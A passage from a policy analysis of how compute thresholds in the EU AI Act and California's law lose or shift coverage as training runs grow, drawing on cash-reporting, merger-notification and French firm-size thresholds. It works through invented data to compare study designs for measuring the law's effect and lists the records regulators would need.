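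Pressure to raise the threshold grew in 2026. In March a House committee sent the full chamber the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. In June the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee complained in a letter to FinCEN that a proposed rule on money laundering had left the threshold unchanged, and he put the number of reports in 2025 at about 21.5 million (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). Lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director on the subject in July (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). By September the Treasury was still only considering an increase (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

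Police agencies are a major reason for the delay. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76% of the agencies that use the reports thought a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime, and about half thought a lower one would help.

FinCEN has lowered the threshold for reporting cash transactions to $1,000 for some money-transfer businesses in Texas and New Mexico, according to Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*. The change could raise the national count of reports even if Americans use no more cash. It also gives these businesses a different threshold from similar businesses elsewhere, which the national rule never did.

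### Fifty years of inflation in sixteen months

Between 1972 and 2023, US prices rose by a factor of about 7.3, or roughly 4% a year. At 4.6-fold growth, the largest AI training runs would take much less time to grow by the same factor. If t is the time in years:

4.6^t = 7.288

t = ln 7.288 / ln 4.6 = 1.986 / 1.526 = 1.30 years, or about 16 months

The result doesn't depend much on which estimate of compute growth is right.

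| What grows | Growth per year | Time to grow 7.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer prices, 1972 to 2023 | 4% | 51 years |
| Largest training runs, at a slower pace | Threefold | 22 months |
| Largest training runs, Epoch AI's 2025 estimate | 4.6-fold | 16 months |
| Largest training runs, at the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard | Fivefold | 15 months |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for 16 months by the start of December 2026. If the largest training runs had kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the EU's threshold would have fallen as far behind them in that time as the cash threshold fell behind prices in 51 years. According to published estimates, the largest run has only about doubled since the summer of 2025, but prices would take almost 18 years to double at 4% inflation.

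The House bill's remedies would not work for compute. Tripling the cash threshold would offset about 28 years of 4% annual inflation, but tripling a compute threshold would offset less than nine months of growth at 4.6-fold a year. If regulators then waited five years to adjust the compute threshold again, the largest training run could grow about 2,000-fold.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Inflation raises nearly all prices, so it pushes ordinary transactions over the threshold along with the largest ones. The growth of the largest training run describes only one developer, while the number of covered models depends on how many others also train above the threshold. From March 2024 to May 2025, the compute used in the largest run with a published estimate grew about ninefold, while Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP grew from 10 to 33.

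The more serious weakness of the comparison is that inflation makes $10,000 buy less each year, while better training methods produce more capable models with the same 10^25 FLOP. Raising the cash threshold to $72,880 would have restored the original rule, but raising a compute threshold in line with the largest runs would not. The cash rule is a good guide to how coverage grows under an unadjusted threshold, but a poor argument for raising a compute threshold.

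Covering another AI model also creates more work than covering another cash transaction. A bank with automated systems can file another few thousand cash reports without changing how it works. For every additional AI model, the developer has to do a new set of risk assessments, and the Commission's small evaluation team has another model to examine.

### Mergers that dropped out of sight

Before 1976, competing American firms often merged quietly. They hoped the two businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time the authorities found out, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of that year required companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large merger. The law exempted small deals on the assumption that they seldom harm competition.

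Congress raised the minimum deal size for merger notification from $15 million to $50 million with effect from 2001. US consumer prices had roughly tripled since 1976, so the increase did little more than restore the threshold's original value. But companies had spent years under a threshold that covered more and more deals, and the increase suddenly exempted many that the authorities had been reviewing. Congress also provided for later adjustments, and the FTC now announces a new and usually higher figure every year. As a result, the vast majority of mergers and acquisitions escape review, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) points out.

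*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used that sudden change to measure the effect of the notification rule. Deals between the old and new thresholds had to be notified before 2001 but not afterwards, while larger deals had to be notified throughout. Both groups faced the same stock-market slump, interest rates and general enthusiasm for mergers, so the larger deals indicate what would probably have happened to the newly exempt ones without the change.

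This design is called difference-in-differences. Suppose competitors completed 100 mergers a year in the newly exempt range before the change and 150 after it, while mergers above the new threshold rose from 80 to 88. The number of larger mergers grew by 10%, so without the change the number of smaller ones would probably have risen to about 110. The exemption accounts for the other 40. In a plain before-and-after comparison, the estimated effect would have been all 50.

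Wollmann found that investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors in that range rose sharply. He attributes effectively the whole rise to firms responding to weaker scrutiny. Much of the old threshold's effect had therefore come from discouraging companies from proposing mergers that the authorities might oppose.

The regulators' records would not have shown this. Regulators would have seen fewer notifications, which looks like a lighter workload, and would have had no official file on a merger that companies no longer had to report. They could still challenge an exempt merger, but only if they heard about it. The European Commission is in a similar position with models under 10^25 FLOP, which it can designate individually if it knows enough about them.

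Wollmann measured enforcement by investigations because blocked mergers are too rare to be useful. In an online appendix, Wollmann explains that companies usually restructure a challenged merger instead of abandoning it. The appendix also deals with a possible weakness of the comparison group, which includes some enormous mergers. The design works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the change in the law, and a takeover worth billions may respond to financial conditions quite differently from one worth $30 million.

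Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that more mergers between competitors need not mean higher prices or worse service. The study it criticised counted mergers and investigations, not what happened to customers. Wollmann's later research on dialysis clinics answers this objection for one industry. Exempt dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, increased companies' control of local markets and reduced the quality of care, according to Microeconomic Insights. Requiring notification of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have brought about $2 billion in benefits and cost about $10 million. Dialysis may be an extreme case, since patients need treatment close to home and even a tiny merger can leave a town with one provider.

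Firms can also choose the size of a deal, which makes comparisons of deals above and below the threshold less reliable. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* avoids this by comparing industries, since a company can adjust the price of a takeover far more easily than it can change its industry. The paper measures how exposed each industry was to the 2001 change, then follows more and less exposed industries for the next two decades using commercial data on deals and census data on businesses.

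### What a raised compute threshold would leave to compare

If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, it would create the same two groups that Wollmann used. Models between the two figures would be newly exempt, and those above 10^26 would stay covered. Based on Epoch AI's list of May 2025, 31 models would have been newly exempt and only two would have stayed covered. Those two would have had to represent the industry-wide trend, and one of them may not have been above 10^26.

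If California raised its threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, every model with a published outside estimate above the old threshold would become exempt. The largest of them, GPT-6 Astra, is estimated at just under 10^27. No covered models would remain to compare with the exempt ones, unless developers had trained larger models for which no one had published an estimate.

Companies with models on both sides of the threshold would weaken the comparison further. Anthropic had five models on Epoch AI's list, one of them above 10^26 FLOP. If the EU had exempted the other four, Anthropic would probably have kept testing them in much the same way, since it still had to maintain the staff and procedures for the fifth. An evaluator who saw little difference between the exempt and covered models could then conclude that the law had no effect, when its effect had spread to the exempt models. This is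 less of a problem in Wollmann's study because mergers are separate events, often between different companies.

The trends before the change would also be hard to establish. Merger researchers can use many years of data to check whether small and large deals normally rise and fall together. The EU's systemic-risk duties have existed only since August 2025, and since then the models near 10^25 FLOP and those near the frontier have come from partly different companies using fast-changing methods. The group between the two thresholds wouldn't stay comparable for long either. In early 2024, 5 × 10^25 FLOP was as much compute as any model was publicly estimated to have used. By late 2026, it was only about a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra.

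A change to the EU's threshold would also be less of a surprise, because companies have been reading about a possible increase since early 2025. A developer that expects its model to become exempt next year may postpone hiring safety staff this year. Comparing safety staffing before and after the exemption would then understate its effect.

The lack of outcome data is the easiest of these problems to solve. Wollmann's method works only because someone records mergers whether or not the law requires notification. Incident reports under the EU's stricter duties would stop for newly exempt AI models on the day the threshold changed. Before then, an evaluator would need to start collecting outcomes that outsiders can observe for any model, such as published test results or Foundation Model Transparency Index scores.

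### French firms that stop at 49 employees

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, so firms that find these laws costly have a reason to stay small. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this incentive to estimate how much the laws cost firms.

Without a legal threshold, the number of firms should fall smoothly as firm size increases. In France, more firms have just below 50 employees than this pattern predicts, and fewer have just above 50. Economists call this clustering "bunching".

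To estimate how many firms stay below 50 employees because of a threshold there, a researcher fits a smooth curve to the numbers of firms at sizes well away from 50, then compares the curve with the actual numbers near 50. Suppose the curve predicts 500 firms with 45 to 49 employees and 400 with 50 to 54, but the actual numbers are 650 and 250. Then about 150 firms that would otherwise have crossed the threshold seem to have stayed below it.

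Economists can use the same data to estimate the cost of the rules. A firm that would ideally have 51 employees loses very little profit by stopping at 49, so even cheap rules are enough to hold it back. A firm that would ideally have 60 loses much more, so only costlier rules would hold it back. The more the rules cost, the further above 50 the shortage of firms extends. Larger firms also provide evidence of the cost. If the rules cost more for every additional employee, all the regulated firms will employ slightly fewer people than they otherwise would, and the whole curve above 50 will be lower than the curve below 50 would predict.

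Garicano and colleagues build these effects into a model by the economist Robert Lucas, in which better managers run larger firms. They fit it to data on the population of French firms between 1995 and 2007 and find that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

Because the model covers the whole economy, Garicano and colleagues can also use it to estimate what France would look like without the rules. An earlier version of their paper put the loss from the rules below 1% of GDP if wages can fall freely and above 5% if they cannot. The estimates differ because firms facing higher labour costs employ fewer people unless pay adjusts. Most of the gap therefore reflects the French labour market, and much less of it reflects the number of firms at 49 employees.

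The law mainly hurt workers and, to a lesser extent, large firms, while small firms gained the most. Small firms could hire more cheaply, and their larger competitors had extra costs. Unregulated firms are therefore a flawed comparison group, because the law changed their position too. Developers below an AI threshold might gain in a similar way if customers or engineers move to them, and comparing them with covered developers would then mix the law's effects on both groups.

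The French estimate depends on the shape of the curve that would have existed without the rules, which nobody can observe. Clustering in official figures doesn't prove that firms stayed small, since some could have hired more people than they reported. The 2.3% is a cost to firms, so a government deciding whether to keep the rules would still have to weigh it against the protection the rules give workers.

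### Looking for clustering among AI models

Applying this method to AI models would mean fitting a curve to very few points. Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI did not try to find every model just below that threshold. If four developers had each kept one model under the threshold, that would be a large response for such a small industry, but researchers could not distinguish it from chance by fitting a curve.

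Compute figures are also much less precise than employee counts. With a 2.2-fold error, the average for Epoch AI's estimates from test scores, a French firm with 49 employees could be recorded as having anywhere from 22 to 108, and the cluster of firms just below 50 would disappear. The published figure for Meta's Movie Gen is just under 10^25 FLOP, but a single model could easily be there by coincidence.

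Official figures would be better, though not perfect. The Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer could choose whichever of two honest counting methods gave the more convenient result. Reported figures might then cluster below 10^25 FLOP even if the actual compute used did not. Developers above the threshold must notify the Commission, but it would also need figures from developers just below. The AI Office could ask for these, because any company with a general-purpose model must document how it built the model. The American state laws require nothing comparable from a company that stays under 10^26 FLOP.

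When training runs grow quickly, a developer that stays below a compute threshold gives up more compute each year. A French firm can remain at 49 employees for years if its market is stable. But suppose an AI developer plans a run of 10^25 FLOP this year and 4.6 times as much next year, and stops at 9 × 10^24 both times. It gives up a tenth of its planned compute in the first year and about four-fifths in the second. Most developers that want to compete with the leading models would probably cross the threshold after a short delay. Any clustering below the threshold might therefore last months rather than years, and an evaluator who collected data once a year could miss it.

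Developers have less reason to cross a compute threshold if they can rely on distillation or on more compute per answer, which the EU's total largely leaves out. French firms had no such easy way to produce with 49 employees what they would have produced with 60.

How far a model falls below the threshold is some evidence of its developer's motive. A developer that limits compute only to avoid the law should stay just below the threshold, because using more compute up to that point would improve the model without adding legal duties. According to McCandlish, many of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were far below 10^26 FLOP, which fits efficient training better than avoidance. Anthropic also had little to gain from keeping some models below California's threshold if others had already made it a large frontier developer, since it would still need a safety framework and staff to carry it out.

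A smaller company planning its first model above 10^26 has a stronger incentive to stay under the threshold, because a single run determines whether it is a frontier developer. If its annual revenue is below $500 million, however, crossing the threshold brings only California's lighter duties. The incentive to stop a run just short of 10^26, at 9 × 10^25 for example, should therefore be strongest for a company with large revenues from another business and no frontier model yet, such as a retailer or a telecoms operator.

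## Study designs that separate a law's effect from a change in coverage

Just as Wollmann needed data on exempt mergers, an evaluator of an AI law needs data on models the law doesn't cover. The evaluator can then compare two dates while holding constant the compute threshold, the distance from the largest training run, the set of developers, or the mix of developers. The evaluator can also compare models on either side of a threshold at the same date. These designs can produce very different results from the same data because they measure different things.

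### An invented EU data set

Suppose an evaluator scores every model above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market in spring 2025, a few months before the AI Act's duties began, and again in spring 2028. The score, out of 100, measures how thoroughly the developer tested the model. At the start of 2028 the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26, too late for any developer to change its testing before the second scoring. The largest training run took 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 10^28 in 2028. For simplicity, a model's score depends only on the year and on whether its developer is large or small.

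| Models above 10^25 FLOP | Number | Of these, above 10^26 | Of these, at least a tenth of the largest run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, large developers | 8 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| 2025, small developers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 2028, large developers | 12 | 10 | 6 | 80 |
| 2028, small developers | 18 | 6 | 2 | 40 |

Averaging the models above the legal threshold in each year gives 54 for 2025 and 65 for 2028, a gain of 11 points.

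Because the data are invented, we also know that without the law, large developers' models would have scored 70 in 2028 and small developers' models 35. The law therefore added 10 points to a large developer's model and 5 to a small developer's, and general progress accounts for the rest.

### Using one threshold for both years

The simplest fix is to apply one threshold to both years, whatever the law said at the time. At 10^25 FLOP, the average rises from 54 to 56, so nine of the 11 points in the official comparison came from raising the threshold, which removed 14 models, 12 of them from small developers. At 10^26 FLOP, the average rises from 60 to 65, but the 2025 figure is based on two models.

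This design needs compute figures and scores for models that the law didn't cover, including those released before the duties began and those that a higher threshold later exempted. The evaluator must also count compute by the same rules in both years.

Comparing models above a fixed compute level across years removes distortions that lawmakers and regulators cause, but not those that come from the industry's growth. Small developers made 20% of the models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 60% in 2028, so the average barely moved even though both small and larger developers improved. The design is useful for supervision because it measures how well developers test models above a given size now compared with before. Even that comparison is loose, because 10^25 FLOP trains a more capable model in 2028 than in 2025.

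### Comparing models at the same distance from the frontier

An evaluator can instead compare models that used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run at the time. The cutoff is then 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 10^27 in 2028. Four models qualify in 2025, with an average of 60. Eight qualify in 2028, with an average of 70, a gain of 10 points.

This comparison assumes that a model a tenth the size of the leader plays much the same role in both years. The assumption was reasonable while the largest runs produced the strongest models, but it is less so if leading developers keep getting their best results from smaller runs, as Anthropic did in 2026.

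The design also depends heavily on the compute used in the largest training run, which companies rarely publish. If a company had secretly trained a model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP in early 2028, the correct cutoff would be 5 × 10^27, and some of the eight models would drop out. The evaluator must also decide whether to measure a model's distance from the largest run at release or on the date of the comparison. GPT-4 had the largest known training run when OpenAI released it, but it used only about a fiftieth of the compute of GPT-6 Astra.

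The groups will be small. The low end of the forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is six new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. With six models, a 30-point change in one model's score moves the group's average by 5 points.

### Following the same developers

In the invented data, four large and two small developers sold models above 10^25 FLOP in both years, and every other small developer was new. If these six developers are weighted equally, their average rises 16.7 points, from 50 to 66.7. This gain is the continuing-units part of the decomposition, with developers as the units instead of short-lived models.

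The evaluator needs to know who owned each developer at each date and which of its models to compare. The evaluator can compare models within a product line, but their training compute may differ widely. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.4 × 10^25 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 5 × 10^25, so training compute in the Sonnet line stayed about the same. In the Opus line it grew about ninefold, from 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus to a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4. An evaluator who followed the Opus line would have compared models on opposite sides of California's threshold.

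The design assumes that the developers who stayed are the ones the evaluator cares about. Companies that did badly may have left the market or sold themselves to a rival, which would make the survivors look better than the original group. The design also leaves out new developers, so if lawmakers set the threshold partly to catch careless newcomers, it can't show whether that worked.

### Reweighting the later group

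Reweighting keeps all the models but changes how much each one counts. Large developers made 80% of the models in 2025 and 40% in 2028. To give the 2028 group the 2025 mix, the evaluator counts each large developer's model twice (80/40) and each small developer's model a third of a time (20/60). The 2028 average becomes:

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72

The gain is 18 points when the evaluator gives the 2028 group the 2025 mix of developers. Giving the 2025 group the 2028 mix instead lowers the 2025 average to 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42, and the gain is 14 points. The first gain is larger because large developers improved more and make up more of the 2025 mix.

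The evaluator must record the characteristics to match on, and models that share them must really be alike. Company size is a crude basis for matching. A small company that trained a 10^25 FLOP model in 2025 was probably an ambitious AI start-up, while a small company that does so in 2028 may be a software firm with a rented cluster. Reweighting by size would treat them as the same kind of developer. The evaluator also should not match on anything the law can change, such as the number of safety staff, because that would remove part of the effect being measured.

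Unequal weights also reduce precision, so by a standard formula the 30 reweighted models give about as much precision as 18 equally weighted ones. Reweighting cannot account for a kind of developer that was present in 2025 but has disappeared by 2028.

| Comparison | 2025 | 2028 | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in force each year | 54 | 65 | +11 | None clearly, because the threshold moved |
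| 10^25 in both years | 54 | 56 | +2 | Are models above this size better tested? |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | 60 | 70 | +10 | Are the largest models of the day better tested? |
| Same six developers | 50 | 66.7 | +16.7 | Have the original developers improved? |
| 2028 models in the 2025 mix | 54 | 72 | +18 | How much would the average have risen with the old mix? |

All five comparisons include the progress that developers would have made without the law. With the 2025 mix, for example, the law caused 9 of the 18 points. Separating the law's effect from that progress requires a comparison group that the law doesn't cover.

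### Difference-in-differences when the group changes

Suppose the evaluator also scored models below 10^25 FLOP. Scores rose from 50 to 60 for large developers' models and from 20 to 25 for small developers' models, with equal numbers of each in both years. The average for this unregulated group rose 7.5 points, from 35 to 42.5, while the average for models above 10^25 FLOP rose 2 points. A plain difference-in-differences therefore gives 2 − 7.5 = −5.5, as if the law had made testing worse, when it actually improved testing for every regulated model.

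Seung-Hyun Hong faced this problem in *Measuring the Effect of Napster on Recorded Music Sales* (2013), which compares the music spending of households with and without internet access before and after the music-sharing service Napster appeared. Early internet users were younger, richer and better educated than the people who came online later. The later group would probably have bought less recorded music even without Napster, so the simple comparison attributes too much of the decline to Napster. Hong therefore matched similar households across both groups and both periods. The results suggest that file sharing explained about 20% of the fall in sales, mostly through households with children aged 6 to 17.

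Models above a fixed compute threshold resemble internet users in those years, since the group keeps growing and later members differ from earlier ones. Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, give a general formula for such cases. For each kind of developer k, let R₁(k) and R₂(k) be the average scores of regulated models at the earlier and later dates, and U₁(k) and U₂(k) those of unregulated models. Let s(k) be the share of kind k among the regulated models at the later date. With a few kinds of developer, the formula becomes:

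Effect = sum over k of s(k) × [(R₂(k) − R₁(k)) − (U₂(k) − U₁(k))]

The evaluator works out a difference-in-differences within each kind of developer, then averages the results using the later group's mix. In the invented data:

- Large developers: (80 − 60) − (60 − 50) = 10
- Small developers: (40 − 30) − (25 − 20) = 5
- Effect: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7

The law raised the average score of the models above 10^25 in 2028 by 7 points, which matches the known truth.

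Many widely used versions of the method assume that the mix within each group is the same at both dates, which economists call stationarity. This assumption lets them pool the regulated models from both dates to calculate the shares, which makes the estimate more precise. Here the pooled group has 20 models from large developers and 20 from small ones, so the result is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. The error is only half a point because the formula compares models of the same kind, so the wrong mix affects only the final averaging. Sant'Anna and Xu prove that the error disappears if the law affects every kind of model equally, even when the mix changes.

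"Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes" also proposes a test that estimates the effect with and without assuming a stable composition, then checks whether the two results differ by more than chance would explain. The paper applies the test to a study which found that a large 2008 tariff cut between South Africa and Mozambique reduced corruption, and finds no sign that a change in composition biased that result. With only a few dozen AI models, the test would probably miss all but the largest errors, so a clean result wouldn't justify pooling models from before and after a law.

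The formula gives the right answer only under three assumptions. First, without the law, regulated and unregulated models from the same kind of developer would have improved by the same amount. This is doubtful if public pressure falls mainly on flagship models. Second, developers had not reacted to the law before the earlier date. The AI Act became law in 2024, so some probably had by spring 2025. If anticipation had already raised large developers' scores from 56 to 60, the law's total effect on them would be 14 points, but the formula would give only 10. Third, each kind of developer has both regulated and unregulated models at both dates. A developer that sells only very large models has no unregulated models to compare.

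### Models on either side of a threshold

Instead of comparing different years, an evaluator can compare models just above and just below a threshold at the same time. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should resemble one trained with 9 × 10^24 in most respects, but only the first is regulated. If the regulated models score much higher, the law is the most likely reason, provided that developers didn't stay below the threshold to avoid the duties.

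This requires accurate compute figures, and the models closest to the threshold are the easiest to put on the wrong side. The invented sample below has five models on each side of the threshold. Their compute estimates alternate between 2.2 times too high and 2.2 times too low, which is the average error of Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from test scores.

| True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Truly above 10^25? | Estimated above 10^25? |
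|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 4 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | **Yes** |
| 7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | No | **Yes** |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^24 | Yes | **No** |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^24 | Yes | **No** |
| 3 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

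Suppose four of ten models are misclassified, two on each side of the compute threshold. If regulated models score 60 and unregulated ones score 40, the true gap is 20 points. The group classified as above the threshold contains three regulated and two unregulated models and averages 52. The other group averages 48, so the measured gap is 4 points. In general, if a fraction w of each group is misclassified, the measured gap is 1 − 2w times the true gap.

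Comparing models further from the threshold would reduce mistakes about which ones the law covers, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and one trained with 10^26 differ in far more than their legal status. The regulator can classify models more reliably than outsiders because it has a record of which ones developers have notified it about. Developers act on their own compute figures, so this record gives the models' legal status even if those figures are somewhat wrong.

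An evaluator could also compare models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which the EU's stricter duties cover but California's law doesn't, with models above 10^26. They would score both groups before and after California's law took effect in January 2026. If the lower group's score rose from 50 to 55 and the upper group's rose from 60 to 70, the upper group's extra 5 points would be the apparent effect of California's law. The EU's duties changed for both groups at the same time, so their effect should mostly cancel out.

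The AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Californian developer that sells one model worldwide therefore does the testing the EU requires, and its American customers get the same tested model. The European Commission reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed its code of practice and are implementing it.

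Suppose a model would score 40 with no law and 60 under either the EU's law or California's, and that being under both adds nothing because they require much the same tests. Comparing models under the EU's law alone with models under both would then show no effect from California's law, even though it would have raised scores by 20 points if the EU had never acted. This comparison measures what California's law adds to the EU's, which may be what a Californian legislator needs to know, but not the effect of regulation as a whole.

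Companies with models on both sides of a threshold also make this comparison less informative, as they would a comparison between exempt and covered models. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1 and o3 were above 10^25 FLOP and that their "mini" versions were probably below it. If OpenAI tests o3 and o3-mini in the same way, comparing them would reveal little about the AI Act's effect.

### What a regulator would have to record now

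Researchers who wait until 2029 will not be able to collect a reliable baseline for 2025 or 2026, because developers will have withdrawn many of the models and may have lost the records. The designs above need five kinds of information.

| Record | What it makes possible | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute band, including bands below the threshold | Applying one threshold to all years, measuring distance from the largest run, comparing models near the line | Developers notify the Commission of models above 10^25; below that, the AI Office has to ask |
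| Dates when each model entered and left the EU market | Sorting models into periods and phases of the law | Developers know; outsiders often have to guess |
| Links between versions and their base models | Following product lines and counting models consistently | Outsiders often can't establish them |
| Developer and its owner at each date | Following companies and reweighting | Mostly public |
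| Outcomes for models below the threshold | Difference-in-differences and comparisons near the line | Patchy, with no duty to report incidents |

Compute bands would reveal less than exact figures and so would be easier to publish. But if the Commission used one band from 10^25 to 10^26 and later moved the threshold to 3 × 10^25, nobody could tell from the bands which older models in that range were above it. Splitting each tenfold range into three bands, each starting at about twice the compute of the last, would leave far fewer models in doubt.

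For models above the threshold, the Commission already has much of this information. According to the European Commission's text of Article 52, a developer's notification must include the information showing that its model meets the condition. But the public list of systemic-risk models that the same article requires doesn't have to state compute, dates or version links. With only a list of names, an evaluator could count models but not place them in any of the designs.

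Records from before August 2026 may also be uneven. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). If large developers began to answer fully only once they could be fined, a comparison of the Commission's files from before and after that date would partly measure the change in how fully they answered.

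The amended articles in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* require every developer of a general-purpose model to keep documents that include the model's evaluation results, and the AI Office can ask for them. The Office could therefore use models below the threshold as a comparison group for test results, but it has no matching data on harm from those models, because only developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents.

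Free and open-source models below the systemic-risk class are exempt from this documentation duty. Many smaller models are open, so a comparison group built from official files could leave out a large number of models. An evaluator would have to score those models directly, which is easier than scoring closed models because anyone can download and test open ones.

Test scores should come with a record of how developers produced them. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request during a test of its dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. If a developer counted refusals as failures one year and as successes the next, its model would appear more dangerous even if its abilities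 had not changed. Martino Lena proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices, so that outsiders can compare them across companies and over time.

The Commission could also make compute figures more comparable. The amended Act lets it specify, by delegated act, how developers must measure and calculate parts of their technical documentation, so that the results are "comparable and verifiable". According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), the Commission's research service published six reports that October on subjects including compute thresholds, a model's reach and how to account for changes in its behaviour.

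### The Act's own timetable

The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out when the Commission must review the law.

| Deadline | Review |
|---|---|
| Every year | Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Wider categories of high-risk use, transparency rules, supervision and governance |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
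| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, with a public report |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

The 2029 report is the first that must cover the whole Act, including the duties for systemic-risk models, which will have applied for four years by then. Models released before August 2025 will have had to comply for only two years. Article 112 does not require the Commission to separate the law's effect from the effect of a change in which models it covers.

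The article requires one figure on composition. The 2028 report must pay attention to how many companies have entered the market since the Act began to apply, and how many of them are small or medium-sized. These counts would show whether the industry was gaining small firms, but they would put a start-up that sells a hiring tool in the same category as one that trained a model with 10^25 FLOP. They also leave out companies that exit the market, and they don't count models.

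For its first yearly review, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission consulted national governments, companies, academics and the public, and analysed databases of AI incidents. The review covered only banned practices and high-risk uses, so it didn't need compute figures. Most governments saw no need to change the lists of these yet and said that there was little concrete data. The incident databases could also help evaluate the model rules if the Commission linked each incident to the model involved. Unlike official reports from developers, such databases can include incidents with models below the threshold, though incidents that attract press coverage are probably overrepresented.

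The July 2026 amendments changed the articles on either side of Article 112 but did not change its deadlines. They also restated that the Commission may change the compute threshold on its own for five years from August 2024, with automatic renewal unless the European Parliament or the Council objects (Council of the European Union, 2026). The first period therefore ends on 1 August 2029, the day before the report on the whole Act is due.

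A new threshold can take effect only after Parliament and the Council have had three months to object, or have both said earlier that they won't. They can extend that period by three months. An evaluator who had the compute bands ready could use the wait to score the models that the new threshold would exclude, while their developers still had to comply.
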